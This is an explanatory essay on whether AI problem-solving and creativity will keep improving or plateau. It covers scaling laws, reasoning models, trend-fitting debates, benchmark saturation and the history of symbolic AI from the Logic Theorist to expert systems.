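# Will machine problem-solving and creativity keep improving without a plateau?

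## What progress and a plateau mean here

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to make machines do things that people need intelligence to do. From the beginning, its aims included solving problems and having new ideas. The British philosopher Margaret Boden noted in *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009) that the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth summer school, which many count as the birth of the field, listed "creativity," "invention" and "discovery." Machines have since become much better at both, which few people dispute, but people disagree about whether the improvement will continue. The disagreement is hard to follow, partly because people use "plateau" for at least four different predictions, and partly because a rising curve on a chart is weaker evidence about the future than it seems.

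### Problem-solving and creativity

AI researchers have long defined a problem as a starting state, a goal, and a set of allowed moves that turn one state into another. Solving it means finding a sequence of moves that leads from the start to the goal. A sliding-tile puzzle fits this definition, and so does proving a theorem, where the axioms are the start, the rules of inference are the moves, and the theorem is the goal. The difficulty is the number of possible sequences. With ten possible moves at every step, there are ten billion sequences of ten steps, so a solver needs some way to guess which moves are worth trying.

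Puzzles, proofs and programs with tests are checkable tasks because a machine can easily check whether the result is right. Many real problems are not checkable in this way. Someone trying to improve a school, for example, has no agreed end goal, and no program can determine whether the school has reached it. Much of the disagreement about plateaus comes from this difference between tasks.

Discussions of creativity usually start from Boden's definition, the ability to come up with ideas that are novel and valuable. Boden's *Creativity in a Nutshell* adds "surprising". "Ideas" covers theories, jokes, recipes and steam engines. "Novel" can mean new to the person who had the idea or new in all of history, and Boden thought the psychology was the same either way. A twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* and likens sleep to knitting up a torn sleeve has been creative, even though Shakespeare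 made the comparison first. The test is hard to apply to a program that has processed a large share of everything ever written, because a phrase that looks new may be a copy.

Boden distinguished three ways of producing such ideas:

- Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as William Harvey did in describing the heart as a pump.
- Exploratory creativity works within an accepted style or theory and finds out what its rules allow. Harold Cohen's drawing program AARON did this, turning out thousands of pictures in one style.
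- Transformational creativity changes the rules, so that people can think what they could not think before. Chemists who assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms had no room for benzene until Friedrich von Kekulé closed the string into a ring.

Boden admitted that the line between exploratory and transformational creativity is blurry, since any small rule change permits something new. In 2009 Boden also judged combinational creativity the hardest kind for computers. Combining two ideas is easy, but choosing which combinations to keep takes enormous knowledge of the world, which no program then had. Today's systems acquire something like that knowledge in the first stage of training.

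### How developers build a current system

That stage is pretraining. Developers take a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, and run it over a very large body of text. At each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and an algorithm then adjusts the numbers so that the piece that came next would have received a higher probability. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right piece. A probability of one in four gives a loss of 1.39, and one in two gives 0.69. Researchers found that loss falls along a smooth curve as models, data and computing power grow, which is why companies were willing to spend so much on increasing all three.

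Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI who co-founded Safe Superintelligence, said in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that pre-training was attractive because developers could use all the data without having to choose among it. But the supply of data is finite.

A pretrained model continues text, and further training makes it follow instructions. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards then trains it on tasks with checkable answers. The model attempts a problem, sometimes over many thousands of steps, and an automatic checker grades the final answer. The algorithm then makes the steps of successful attempts more probable and the steps of failed ones less so. Sutskever pointed out that, in this simple form, the model learns nothing from a long attempt until it is over. A chess player who loses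 a piece knows at once that something went wrong. A value function would give the model a similar running estimate of how well an attempt is going, and Sutskever expected that adding one would make the training more efficient.

Training of this kind produced reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1-preview, in September 2024. With reasoning models, developers could increase inference compute, the computing power used to run a finished model, as well as model size. The same model can often solve harder problems if it can write more before answering.

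Finally, developers run the model as an agent, using ordinary software to put it in a loop. The model outputs a command, such as "run these tests". The software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then outputs the next command. The loop can run for hours, and the model may correct its earlier mistakes or add to them.

### Four claims that go by one name

Progress here means that new systems can do what earlier ones could not. A model that does the same work for a tenth of the price is useful, but it counts as progress only if someone spends the saving on harder work. A plateau is a lasting period in which new systems gain little or no ability. A few months without gains don't qualify, because they can simply reflect the timing of releases. OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in the summer of 2025 and revived talk of a plateau, but Google's Gemini 3 had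 quietened it by November, as Landymore recounted in *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*.

The boldest claim is that **gains will stop**. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), by Haosen Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania, comes closest to it. The researchers expect capabilities to level off soon unless there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning models. They offered this as a plausible alternative forecast, although a later version of the paper has the firmer title *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, told The Guardian that hitting a wall was "a clear possibility" but unlikely.

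A milder claim is that **gains will slow**. The expert panel behind Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on AI leans this way about one source of progress, building ever larger systems. It concluded that this approach costs too much and is running short of new high-quality data, and it expects the next phase to rely on smarter algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*). The panel did not forecast a general slowdown. It wrote that if the current pace holds, the next five years should surprise people as much as the last five (Smith, 2026, *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*). Each extra dollar can buy less improvement than the one before without slowing yearly improvement, provided that spending keeps growing.

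Other people expect **gains to continue only on checkable tasks**. The futurist Ramez Naam, in a 2026 guest post on the economics blog Noahpinion, predicted superhuman ability in formal mathematics and parts of programming, where machines can generate endless practice problems and mark them. Naam pointed to an AI proof that settled the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, and argued that such feats need not bring superhuman judgement elsewhere. Sutskever compared today's models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours. Another student practises for 100 hours and also does well, and most people would expect the second to have the better career. The 2025 blog post *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, from Second Thoughts, left open whether a model with real insight in mathematics would have a head start in messier fields. It added that nobody is sure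 how well people transfer insight either.

The last claim is that **further gains need an idea nobody has yet**. Sutskever told Patel that a hundred times more computing power would make a difference but would not transform everything, because models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, wants an entirely new kind of model that learns from physical data as well as language. Benchmark scores may still rise steadily for years without the missing idea, which on this view is how to learn as people do. Days after the interview, Sutskever clarified that current methods would keep delivering gains without stalling, but that "something important" would still be missing, The Decoder (2025) reported.

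The opposing view is that gains will continue or speed up. Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) that continued progress is the sensible default assumption and that anyone predicting a halt should explain why. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined.

Evidence against one of the four claims may not count against the others. For example, a new proof by a machine is strong evidence that gains have not stopped, but it doesn't show that they extend beyond checkable tasks, because a proof is about as checkable as a task can be.

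### Why a trend line cannot settle it

Most charts of AI progress show a trend that viewers are inclined to extend. The standard objection is that nothing grows exponentially for ever and that growth usually follows an S-curve, which flattens towards a ceiling. An S-curve looks exponential early on, so the same data can fit both views.

If an S-curve and an exponential both start at 1 with the same growth rate *r*, and the S-curve has a ceiling of 100, then at time *t* the exponential is E = e^(rt) and the S-curve is S = 100 / (1 + 99e^(−rt)). Their ratio is E/S = (99 + E)/100, so the exponential is exactly (E − 1) percent higher than the S-curve.

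| Exponential | S-curve | Exponential is higher by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0% |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1% |
| 4 | 3.9 | 3% |
| 8 | 7.5 | 7% |
| 11 | 10.0 | 10% |
| 16 | 13.9 | 15% |
| 32 | 24.4 | 31% |
| 64 | 39.3 | 63% |
| 128 | 56.4 | 127% |

The S-curve and the exponential differ by no more than 10% until the S-curve reaches a tenth of its ceiling. If a single measurement can easily be off by 30%, they are hard to tell apart until the S-curve is at about a quarter of its ceiling. After that they separate quickly. If the exponential doubles every seven months and the ceiling is 100, the S-curve takes about two years to climb from 1 to 10 and less than two more to reach 50, the inflection point, after which each month adds less than the month before. Nobody knows the ceiling in advance. If it were 1,000, the gap would be only 1% when the exponential reaches 11.

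METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, and reported that this "time horizon" had been doubling about every seven months. METR's researchers also tried an S-curve and found an inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to METR's results for 15 leading models and put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, which had already passed. They minimised errors in the task lengths themselves, so the newest models, which have the longest tasks, had the most influence on the fit. METR fitted its trend line by minimising errors in the logarithms of the task lengths, which gives every doubling equal weight. Ge and colleagues conceded that the comparison was unfair and that data alone could not rule out either continued exponential growth or an S-curve. The more elaborate model they preferred gave much the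 same forecasts as METR's exponential until about July 2026.

Each point on the chart is an estimate from a statistical model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) refitted METR's data in several ways, and one alternative predicted the AI models' successes better overall than the original chart's method.

Alexander put the S-curve fitted by Ge and colleagues, the Wharton School team, at the top of a list of mistaken claims of a slowdown, because of where the next model released fell relative to the curve. The list also includes years of forecasts that solar power was about to level off. His criticism of the timing is fair, but a forecaster who predicts a slowdown too early may still be right that one will come.

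The apparent size of an improvement also depends on how it is measured. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and fails if it makes a single mistake, has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task. At 99.9% accuracy, it has an even chance of finishing a 693-step task. That is a gain of less than one percentage point in accuracy per step, but a tenfold gain in task length.

A long smooth trend can also consist of several S-curves laid end to end. In Alexander's example, the airspeed record rose through successive generations of engine, each of which improved and then reached its limit. The record stopped at about 3,500 km/h when nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation. Ge and colleagues analyzed mathematically how component technologies combine when their effects multiply. With four components, overall growth starts at four times the rate of one alone, then falls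 to three times, two times, one times and finally zero as they level off one by one. A steady trend therefore depends on a steady supply of new inventions, which past growth does not guarantee.

Understanding the process that drives the trend could settle the question, including how fast data centres can grow and where new training data will come from. For people who claim no such understanding, Alexander proposed a rule of thumb called Lindy's law, under which a trend is expected to last about as long again as it already has. If AI's trend began in 2019, it has lasted seven years, and the simplest version of the rule gives it a 7/9 chance of lasting two more, which leaves a 22% chance that it ends sooner. If it began in 2012, when Sutskever's "age of research" begins, the chance that it ends within two years falls to 12.5%. The rule is a reasonable guard against declaring the end of a trend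 merely because it has gone on for a while, but it contains no information about AI.

### When a test runs out of questions

Stalled scores on a benchmark, or standard test, are what people most often mistake for a plateau. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 language-model benchmarks and found nearly half of them saturated. It counts a benchmark as saturated when the best models are near the highest achievable score and too close together for the test to separate them.

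Their index compares the best model with the fifth best. It equals exp(−z²), where z is the gap between the two scores divided by the gap's standard error, so 1 means no detectable difference. To stop huge tests from dominating, they calculate the error as if the test had only the square root of its real number of questions. On a test of 400 questions, scores of 95% and 93% give an index of 0.93, which is very high saturation. A new model could be far more capable than both and still score at most five points above the best one.

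Scores of 20% and 18% on the same test give an equally high index, 0.97, but it means something different because four fifths of the questions are still unsolved. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation. It may reflect a real limit in current models, or only faulty questions and noisy scoring, and a new kind of model can end it. Evidence of a plateau in ability would have to look like this second case. Successive models would score close together on sound tests with many questions left to solve, and the next generation would score about the same.

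## Programs built to imitate human thinking, 1956 to 2019

Progress in AI has stalled before, several times after early successes in cognitive simulation, which means writing programs that follow the steps people seem to take when solving a problem.

### The Logic Theorist and the General Problem Solver

Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw of the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, and Herbert Simon of the Carnegie Institute of Technology started with elementary logic. Their program, the Logic Theorist, first ran in 1956. It stored axioms and known theorems and mostly worked backwards from the statement it had to prove. Given "p implies p", for example, it found the known theorem "p implies (p or p)". It then had only to prove "(p or p) implies p", which was an axiom.

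Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958), in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, reported that the Logic Theorist program proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a classic treatise on logic. They credited its success to heuristics, rules of thumb like the ones people use. One heuristic was to try substitutions only in theorems that resembled the target, which ruled out about nine in ten. They estimated that their main exhaustive method would take hundreds or even thousands of years to find proofs that the Logic Theorist found in minutes.

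That comparison made the heuristics look better than they were. The logician Hao Wang soon wrote a program that used no heuristics and proved all 52 theorems in under five minutes. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) used this result to argue against the whole approach.

The Logic Theorist was also only a loose imitation of human thinking. Newell and colleagues built it to prove theorems, believing it would need human methods to succeed, and looked for resemblances to people afterwards. Among those they found was that it depended on hints, much as people do. It could not prove one particular theorem from the axioms alone, but it took fifteen minutes when they supplied an earlier theorem as a hint, and about ten seconds when it had all the earlier ones.

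To develop the General Problem Solver (GPS), Newell and Simon asked volunteers to think aloud while solving logic problems, and transcribed what they said. From the transcripts they inferred each person's apparent goals and the rules the person tried, then wrote general procedures to reproduce this behavior. GPS could print its own steps, so they could compare its output with a transcript line by line. The two partly matched. One volunteer remarked that rule 6 should have been applied only to the left-hand side, and went back to correct the mistake. Newell and Simon acknowledged that nothing in GPS corresponded to this.

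The central procedure in GPS is means-ends analysis. As a University of Texas teaching note, *General Problem Solver (GPS)*, explains, the program needs two things besides the problem's start, goal and moves: a way to detect differences between two states, and a table linking each kind of difference to the moves that may reduce it. It then runs a loop:

1. Compare the current state with the goal and pick the most important difference.
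2. Look up a move that reduces it.
3. If the rules allow the move, make it and return to step 1.
4. If they don't, set a subgoal of reaching a state where they do, and run the same loop on the subgoal.

The Tower of Hanoi, which the psychologist John Anderson (1993) used to explain Newell and Simon's theory, shows how the loop works. Three discs sit on the left peg with the largest at the bottom, and the solver has to move them all to the right peg, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The most important difference from the goal is that the large disc is on the wrong peg, but the other two discs are on top of it. Both have to go to the middle peg, with the medium disc at the bottom. The small disc is on top of the medium one, so it has to move out of the way first.

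| Move | Reason | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | large, medium, small | | |
| 1. Small to right | Frees the medium disc | large, medium | | small |
| 2. Medium to middle | Frees the large disc | large | medium | small |
| 3. Small to middle | Clears the right peg | large | medium, small | |
| 4. Large to right | Removes the first difference | | medium, small | large |
| 5. Small to left | Frees the medium disc | small | medium | large |
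| 6. Medium to right | Removes the second difference | small | | large, medium |
| 7. Small to right | Removes the last difference | | | large, medium, small |

Seven moves is the shortest possible solution, and the program needs no trial and error, because each subgoal leaves only one place to put the disc in the way. Ruez and Newell describe human solvers as starting with guided trial and error, following rules such as never moving the same disc twice in a row, and only later learning to set subgoals from the largest disc down.

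### Where the method failed

A person had done much of the work before the General Problem Solver (GPS) started. For the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, someone had described the problem as discs and pegs and ranked the large disc above the small one. With the ranking reversed, the program would put the small disc on its final peg first and then have to remove it. In logic, Newell, Shaw and Simon sorted twelve rules by hand into eight that made large changes and four that made small ones, so that a program could plan using only the eight. Dreyfus argued that a program that had to make this distinction itself would need a second program to identify what mattered, and so on without end.

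Means-ends analysis fails on some problems even with a good description. For example, all the methods then known for solving a Rubik's Cube disturb finished parts along the way, and the standard version of means-ends analysis does not allow a solver to undo a subgoal it has reached.

Another problem is the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possible sequences as a search goes deeper. Heuristics only postpone it. A chess position offers about 35 legal moves, which gives roughly 2.3 trillion sequences of eight moves. A rule of thumb that keeps only the five most promising moves each time reduces that to 390,625. But at sixteen moves, the reduced search grows to about 150 billion sequences, and the rule may have discarded the winning move at the first step.

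### Four predictions for 1967

On 14 November 1957, Simon told a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh that machines could already think, learn and create, and made four predictions for the next ten years. The predictions appeared in print in *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958).

| Prediction | By 1967 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion | Amateur play | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
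| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | No | A program proved the Robbins conjecture, open since the 1930s, in 1996 |
| A computer will write music that critics value | No clear case | In 1997 an Oregon audience took a piece by David Cope's program for real Bach |
| Most theories in psychology will be programs, or statements about programs | No | Computer models became common but never the majority |

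According to Dreyfus, Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 35 moves in October 1960. The chess prediction came true thirty years late, through a search far larger than a person could do. The theorem prediction is harder to date. The program that proved the Robbins conjecture in 1996 proved something important but didn't discover it, because people had already posed the conjecture. Recent AI proofs such as the Navier–Stokes one are arguably more important, but people posed that problem too. Psychologists and mathematicians heavily criticized the psychology prediction at once, as Gigerenzer and Goldstein recount, and it has held up worst of the three.

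Simon and Newell correctly predicted what machines would eventually do in chess and mathematics, but they wrongly assumed that a method that handled easy cases would need only moderate extension to handle hard ones.

### Dreyfus and Lighthill

Dreyfus saw the same pattern of dramatic early success on simple tasks followed by diminishing returns in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. He explained this by pointing to what people do before they start to calculate. A chess player whose transcript Simon had published began by noticing that a rook was undefended. The player had not checked every piece in turn, since people consider fewer than a hundred positions per move. The look of the whole board had drawn the player's attention to the rook, and the player then began "counting out" the possibilities.

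Dreyfus thought the difficulty was worse outside games, because nobody can list the relevant facts in advance. Someone betting on a horse normally considers its age, jockey and past results. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just quarrelled with the owner. A program could never finish checking every possibility like these, but if it ignored them it would sometimes miss a fact that mattered. He concluded that digital computers could manage rote association and simple formal tasks, could make only limited progress in chess and Go, and could not handle ordinary language at all.

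Seymour Papert of MIT wrote a long rebuttal, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, and in 1967 MIT's chess program Mac Hack beat Dreyfus. Dreyfus's diagnosis of the stall was still good, because hand-written programs had trouble working out what is relevant for decades. He also quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon's suggestion of a machine that would naturally work with patterns and vague similarities, which is a fair description of a neural network.

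The mistake was to infer the limits of digital computers from the limits of programs made of explicit facts and rules. Neural networks also run on digital chips, and every step is ordinary arithmetic. In the May 2024 lecture *Alchemy and AI*, Wollowski (2024) revisited the four stalled areas and judged that neural networks now outperformed people in all of them except problem solving. Four months later OpenAI released o1-preview, and reasoning models have since made that exception much harder to defend.

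The second attack did more damage. In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council, which funded university research, asked the applied mathematician Sir James Lighthill for an outsider's view of AI. The council published his assessment, with replies, the next year as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Lighthill blamed AI's disappointing results mainly on the combinatorial explosion. He argued that programs succeeded only when their programmers had put in a great deal of human knowledge about one narrow subject, as with DENDRAL, which inferred the structure of molecules from mass-spectrometer readings. By his account, general problem solvers had always disappointed, and the best chess programs played like English county club players.

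Lighthill therefore expected practical automation and brain modelling to advance separately, and work on general intelligence to wither. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland replied that research on general intelligence had its own aim, to find out what mechanisms can produce intelligent behaviour, and that the other two fields could hardly flourish without it.

Lighthill's main forecast held up, as nobody in the twentieth century built a general system that could learn from a large body of knowledge. But he also wrote that recognition of handwriting appeared "completely out of reach" and that the large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech had been wholly wasted. By the late 1990s, banks were using neural networks to read handwritten cheques, and shops were selling dictation software.

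### Expert systems and cognitive architectures

The next boom was in expert systems, which followed DENDRAL's approach. An expert system consists of a list of if–then rules, which engineers write after interviewing specialists, and a program that chains the rules together. MYCIN, built at Stanford in the 1970s to diagnose blood infections, had several hundred rules. One was roughly this: if the infection is a primary bacteraemia, the sample came from a normally sterile site, and the organism probably entered through the gut, then there is suggestive evidence (0.7 on a scale up to 1) that the organism is *Bacteroides*. Digital Equipment Corporation's XCON checked customers' computer orders and eventually used thousands of rules.

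Expert systems worked, and some saved their owners a lot of money, but each one became harder to improve as it grew. Specialists could not put much of their knowledge into words, and each new rule could conflict with existing ones. With 500 rules there are about 125,000 pairs that might conflict, and with 10,000 rules there are about 50 million. The systems also could not detect when a problem was outside their subject, so a medical program given the symptoms of a rusty car would look for a disease. Developers had to start almost from nothing on each new subject. By the end of the 1980s companies were cutting back, and the field entered its second "AI winter", a period when funding and confidence fall sharply.

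Some researchers kept to the original aim of modelling people and built cognitive architectures, which are fixed sets of mental mechanisms meant to serve for every task. Newell, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom began building one, Soar, in the early 1980s. When Soar has no rule for choosing its next move, it sets up a subgoal to settle the choice and stores the result as a rule it can reuse. Ruiz and Newell used Soar to model how people learn the subgoal strategy for the Tower of Hanoi.

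In Anderson's ACT-R, every remembered fact has an activation that determines how quickly and reliably the model retrieves it. The basic part of this activation is B = ln(Σ tⱼ^(−0.5)), where tⱼ is the time since the fact's j-th use, so activation falls with disuse and rises with practice. Such models predict people's response times and errors well, and Anderson's group developed successful tutoring programs alongside them. The models did much less to widen the range of problems machines could solve, because someone still had to supply the starting knowledge for each task.

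### The bitter lesson and the reply to it

Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, drew a general rule from this record in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that building human knowledge into programs always helps at first, but then the gains level off and the built-in knowledge gets in the way. In his view, breakthroughs come from general methods that can use more computing power, and only search and learning seem to scale without limit.

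In chess, programs using deep search beat Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Go followed about twenty years later, once programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition competition run by DARPA, the American military research agency, statistical models beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Deep learning later relied on even less human knowledge. In computer vision, researchers first designed features such as edges by hand, and later used networks that learn their own.

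Researchers keep making the mistake because their projects are short. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, it rises about a thousandfold over twenty years but less than threefold during a three-year project, so human knowledge looks like the only way to get ahead.

Four victories picked in hindsight don't establish a law, and the one in chess relied partly on human knowledge. A search needs a way to score the positions it reaches, and Deep Blue's engineers wrote its scoring function by hand with help from grandmasters. Lighthill had already remarked of earlier programs that people supplied the intelligence in this function and the computer supplied speed. Designers also built into vision networks the assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in the image.

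Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017) had argued two years earlier, in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, that the general methods themselves owe a great deal to the study of brains and behaviour. They work at DeepMind, several trained as neuroscientists, and they have an interest in the conclusion, but specific historical examples support it. Artificial neurons date from attempts in the 1940s to describe what real ones compute. The layered structure of vision networks follows recordings from the visual cortex of mammals.

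Temporal-difference learning, which trains the running estimates of success that game programs use, grew out of research on animal conditioning. After each step it adjusts the estimated value V of the previous state s:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, α sets the speed of learning and γ discounts future rewards. The program learns from the change between one prediction and the next, without waiting for the final result. This explains why an animal that has learned that a bell means food also learns to respond to a light that precedes the bell, even if food never follows the light, because the bell has acquired value of its own. Sutton and Andrew Barto worked on this effect in 1981.

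Experience replay is a third example. DeepMind's 2015 Atari-playing program stored past moments of play and trained on them again in random order. Hassabis and colleagues trace this idea to theories of how the hippocampus replays memories to the rest of the brain. DeepMind (2019) later described research on replay in AI and neuroscience as having developed in parallel, which suggests that the AI method drew less directly on neuroscience.

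The two positions are compatible. Sutton objected to building in the contents of minds, such as what people know about chess or space, and wanted programmers to build in only methods of discovery. Psychology and neuroscience supplied several of those methods, but copying the steps that people report taking failed.

### What ended the stalls

Machine ability can keep rising through an AI winter. Chess programs improved through both winters, from county club level in 1972 to beating the world champion in 1997. In Britain, the loss of confidence after the Lighthill report lasted almost a decade, until a review meeting in 1982 led to new funding for knowledge-based systems under the Alvey Programme. The second winter followed the expert systems boom and lasted from the late 1980s into the 1990s.

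Machine translation comes closer to a true plateau. Five American government agencies had spent about $16 million on it by 1964, and in 1966 a review by the US National Academy of Sciences found that the work had produced very little of use. The field did not really recover until around 1990, when researchers at IBM had programs learn from large collections of translated text. The stall lasted roughly 25 years despite more work on hand-written grammar, and it ended when researchers combined a different method with far more data and computing power.

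This supports the view that a particular approach can stop producing improvements and leave the field waiting for a new idea. It is weaker evidence that progress as a whole will stop, since another approach eventually worked in each of these areas. But new approaches could take a long time to find, and the field may not find the next one.

There are also too few cases to say how often stalls occur. There were two AI winters in the 63 years from 1956 to 2019. If winters occur independently and at a constant rate, which is doubtful, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from one every 260 years to one every nine.

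Unlike GPS and expert systems, current models improve with more computing power, as the scaling laws describe. A faster computer helped GPS little because the number of sequences to search grew faster than any increase in speed could offset, and it helped expert systems little because people had to write the rules. However, earlier researchers could wait for computers to become cheaper, while recent progress has also depended on companies spending far more each year, and a loss of confidence could interrupt that spending.

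## Scaling laws and diminishing returns

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to many training runs to estimate how well a larger model will perform before they train it. People who expect continued gains point out that these formulas have held across a huge range of model sizes, while those who expect a plateau point out that each improvement costs far more than the last.

### A formula for loss

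Jordan Hoffmann, Sebastian Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. The losses fitted this formula:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the loss.
- N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network.
- D is the number of tokens in the training text. A token is a word or part of a word.
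- E is the floor, the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. It exists because most sentences can continue in more than one way.
- A, B, a and b are constants that come out of the fit.

The term A/N^a is the extra loss from having too small a model, and B/D^b is the extra loss from having too little text. Both shrink as N and D grow, but neither reaches zero.

The DeepMind team put E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, a at 0.34 and b at 0.28. Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data from one of the team's charts and could not reproduce those values. The team's margins of error were so narrow that they would have required more than 600,000 training runs. The refit put E at 1.82, A at 482, B at 2,085, a at 0.35 and b at 0.37, which raises the floor and makes extra text more useful than the original values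 implied. The table applies the corrected constants to a model whose parameter count and training text both grow tenfold at each step. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so each step needs a hundred times the computing power.

| Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Loss | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 | 2.53 | |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 | 2.13 | 0.40 |
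| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.96 | 0.18 |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.88 | 0.08 |
| 10 trillion | 200 trillion | 1.2 × 10^28 | 1.84 | 0.03 |

At 100 billion parameters the loss is only 0.14 above the floor, so it cannot fall by another 0.18, however much computing power developers use. Halving the remaining distance to the floor always takes about seven times the parameters, seven times the text and 49 times the computing power. Developers have to increase parameters and text together, because with 200 billion tokens the loss of even an infinitely large model would not fall below 1.97.

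However, the constants describe a single training recipe, and recipes improve. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on every combination of the public model designs and text collections of 2019 to 2025. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because losses on different training data are not comparable. Better data gave the same results with a twelfth of the computing power, and better designs did so with a little over a quarter. The two effects were mostly independent, so together they were equivalent to about a 44-fold increase in computing power.

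Patel and Han warn that careful filtering may help large models less than small ones. They also think better designs helped mainly by making very large runs possible, since older networks tended to break down at that size.

The formula contains no dates, so how fast loss falls from year to year depends on how fast spending grows and recipes improve.

### The "wall" of late 2024

In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported that a new version of Google's Gemini had fallen short of the company's hopes and that Anthropic's largest planned model, Claude 3.5 Opus, was late. Anthropic never released it. In December, Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* noted that over the past year the leading companies had released smaller models that did surprisingly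 well, but no larger ones that were dramatically better.

Sutskever told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. His new company, Safe Superintelligence, had far less money than its rivals, which gave him a motive to believe this, but he had also been one of the best-known advocates of scaling. In December he told the NeurIPS conference that pretraining as people knew it would end, because there is only one internet. In the 2025 interview with Patel, he described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, followed by a return to research.

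In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that scaling laws are observations, like Moore's law about computer chips, and could stop holding at any time. He also argued that they track how well a model predicts words, which can improve without the model understanding more. He therefore expected invented facts and unreliable reasoning to persist however large the models became. He proposed combining neural networks with programs that manipulate explicit symbols.

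In a different account from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Anthropic had finished Claude 3.5 Opus and it had scaled as expected, but the company used it to produce training data for the mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to judge Sonnet's output. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for its previous large model and $15 for Sonnet, so if it could move most of Opus's ability into Sonnet, it had little commercial reason to sell the more expensive model.

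OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. According to figures that became public in late 2026, GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876 on OpenAI's test data, compared with about 0.904 for GPT-4o. The larger model still predicted text better, so the scaling law had not broken. But the improvement was expensive, and by then there was a cheaper way to gain ability.

OpenAI had released o1-preview, a reasoning model, two months before the reports that scaling was hitting a wall. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who had earlier built poker programs, told a TED conference that letting one of those programs think for 20 seconds about a hand had helped as much as making its model 100,000 times larger. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that governments were writing AI laws on the assumption that progress would come from larger pretraining runs, just as companies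 were turning to other methods. Epoch AI dates the acceleration in its measures to around when reasoning models arrived.

Marcus was right that loss and ability are different. He expected ability to improve more slowly than loss, but over the next year the ability of OpenAI's models improved faster than their loss did.

### OpenAI's loss figures

Companies rarely publish their models' losses, because competitors could use them to work out where a company stands. But on 22 November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave the loss of the company's base models (the models as they are after pretraining) on a fixed sample of its own code. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so "log-perplexity" is another name for loss. Code is more predictable than ordinary prose, which is one reason these values are so much lower than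 those in the table above.

GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began solving open mathematical problems about 0.76. If the logarithms are natural, the typical probability they gave the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% to 47%.

Most of that improvement came in 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the pretraining loss of OpenAI's 13 models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speedup of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

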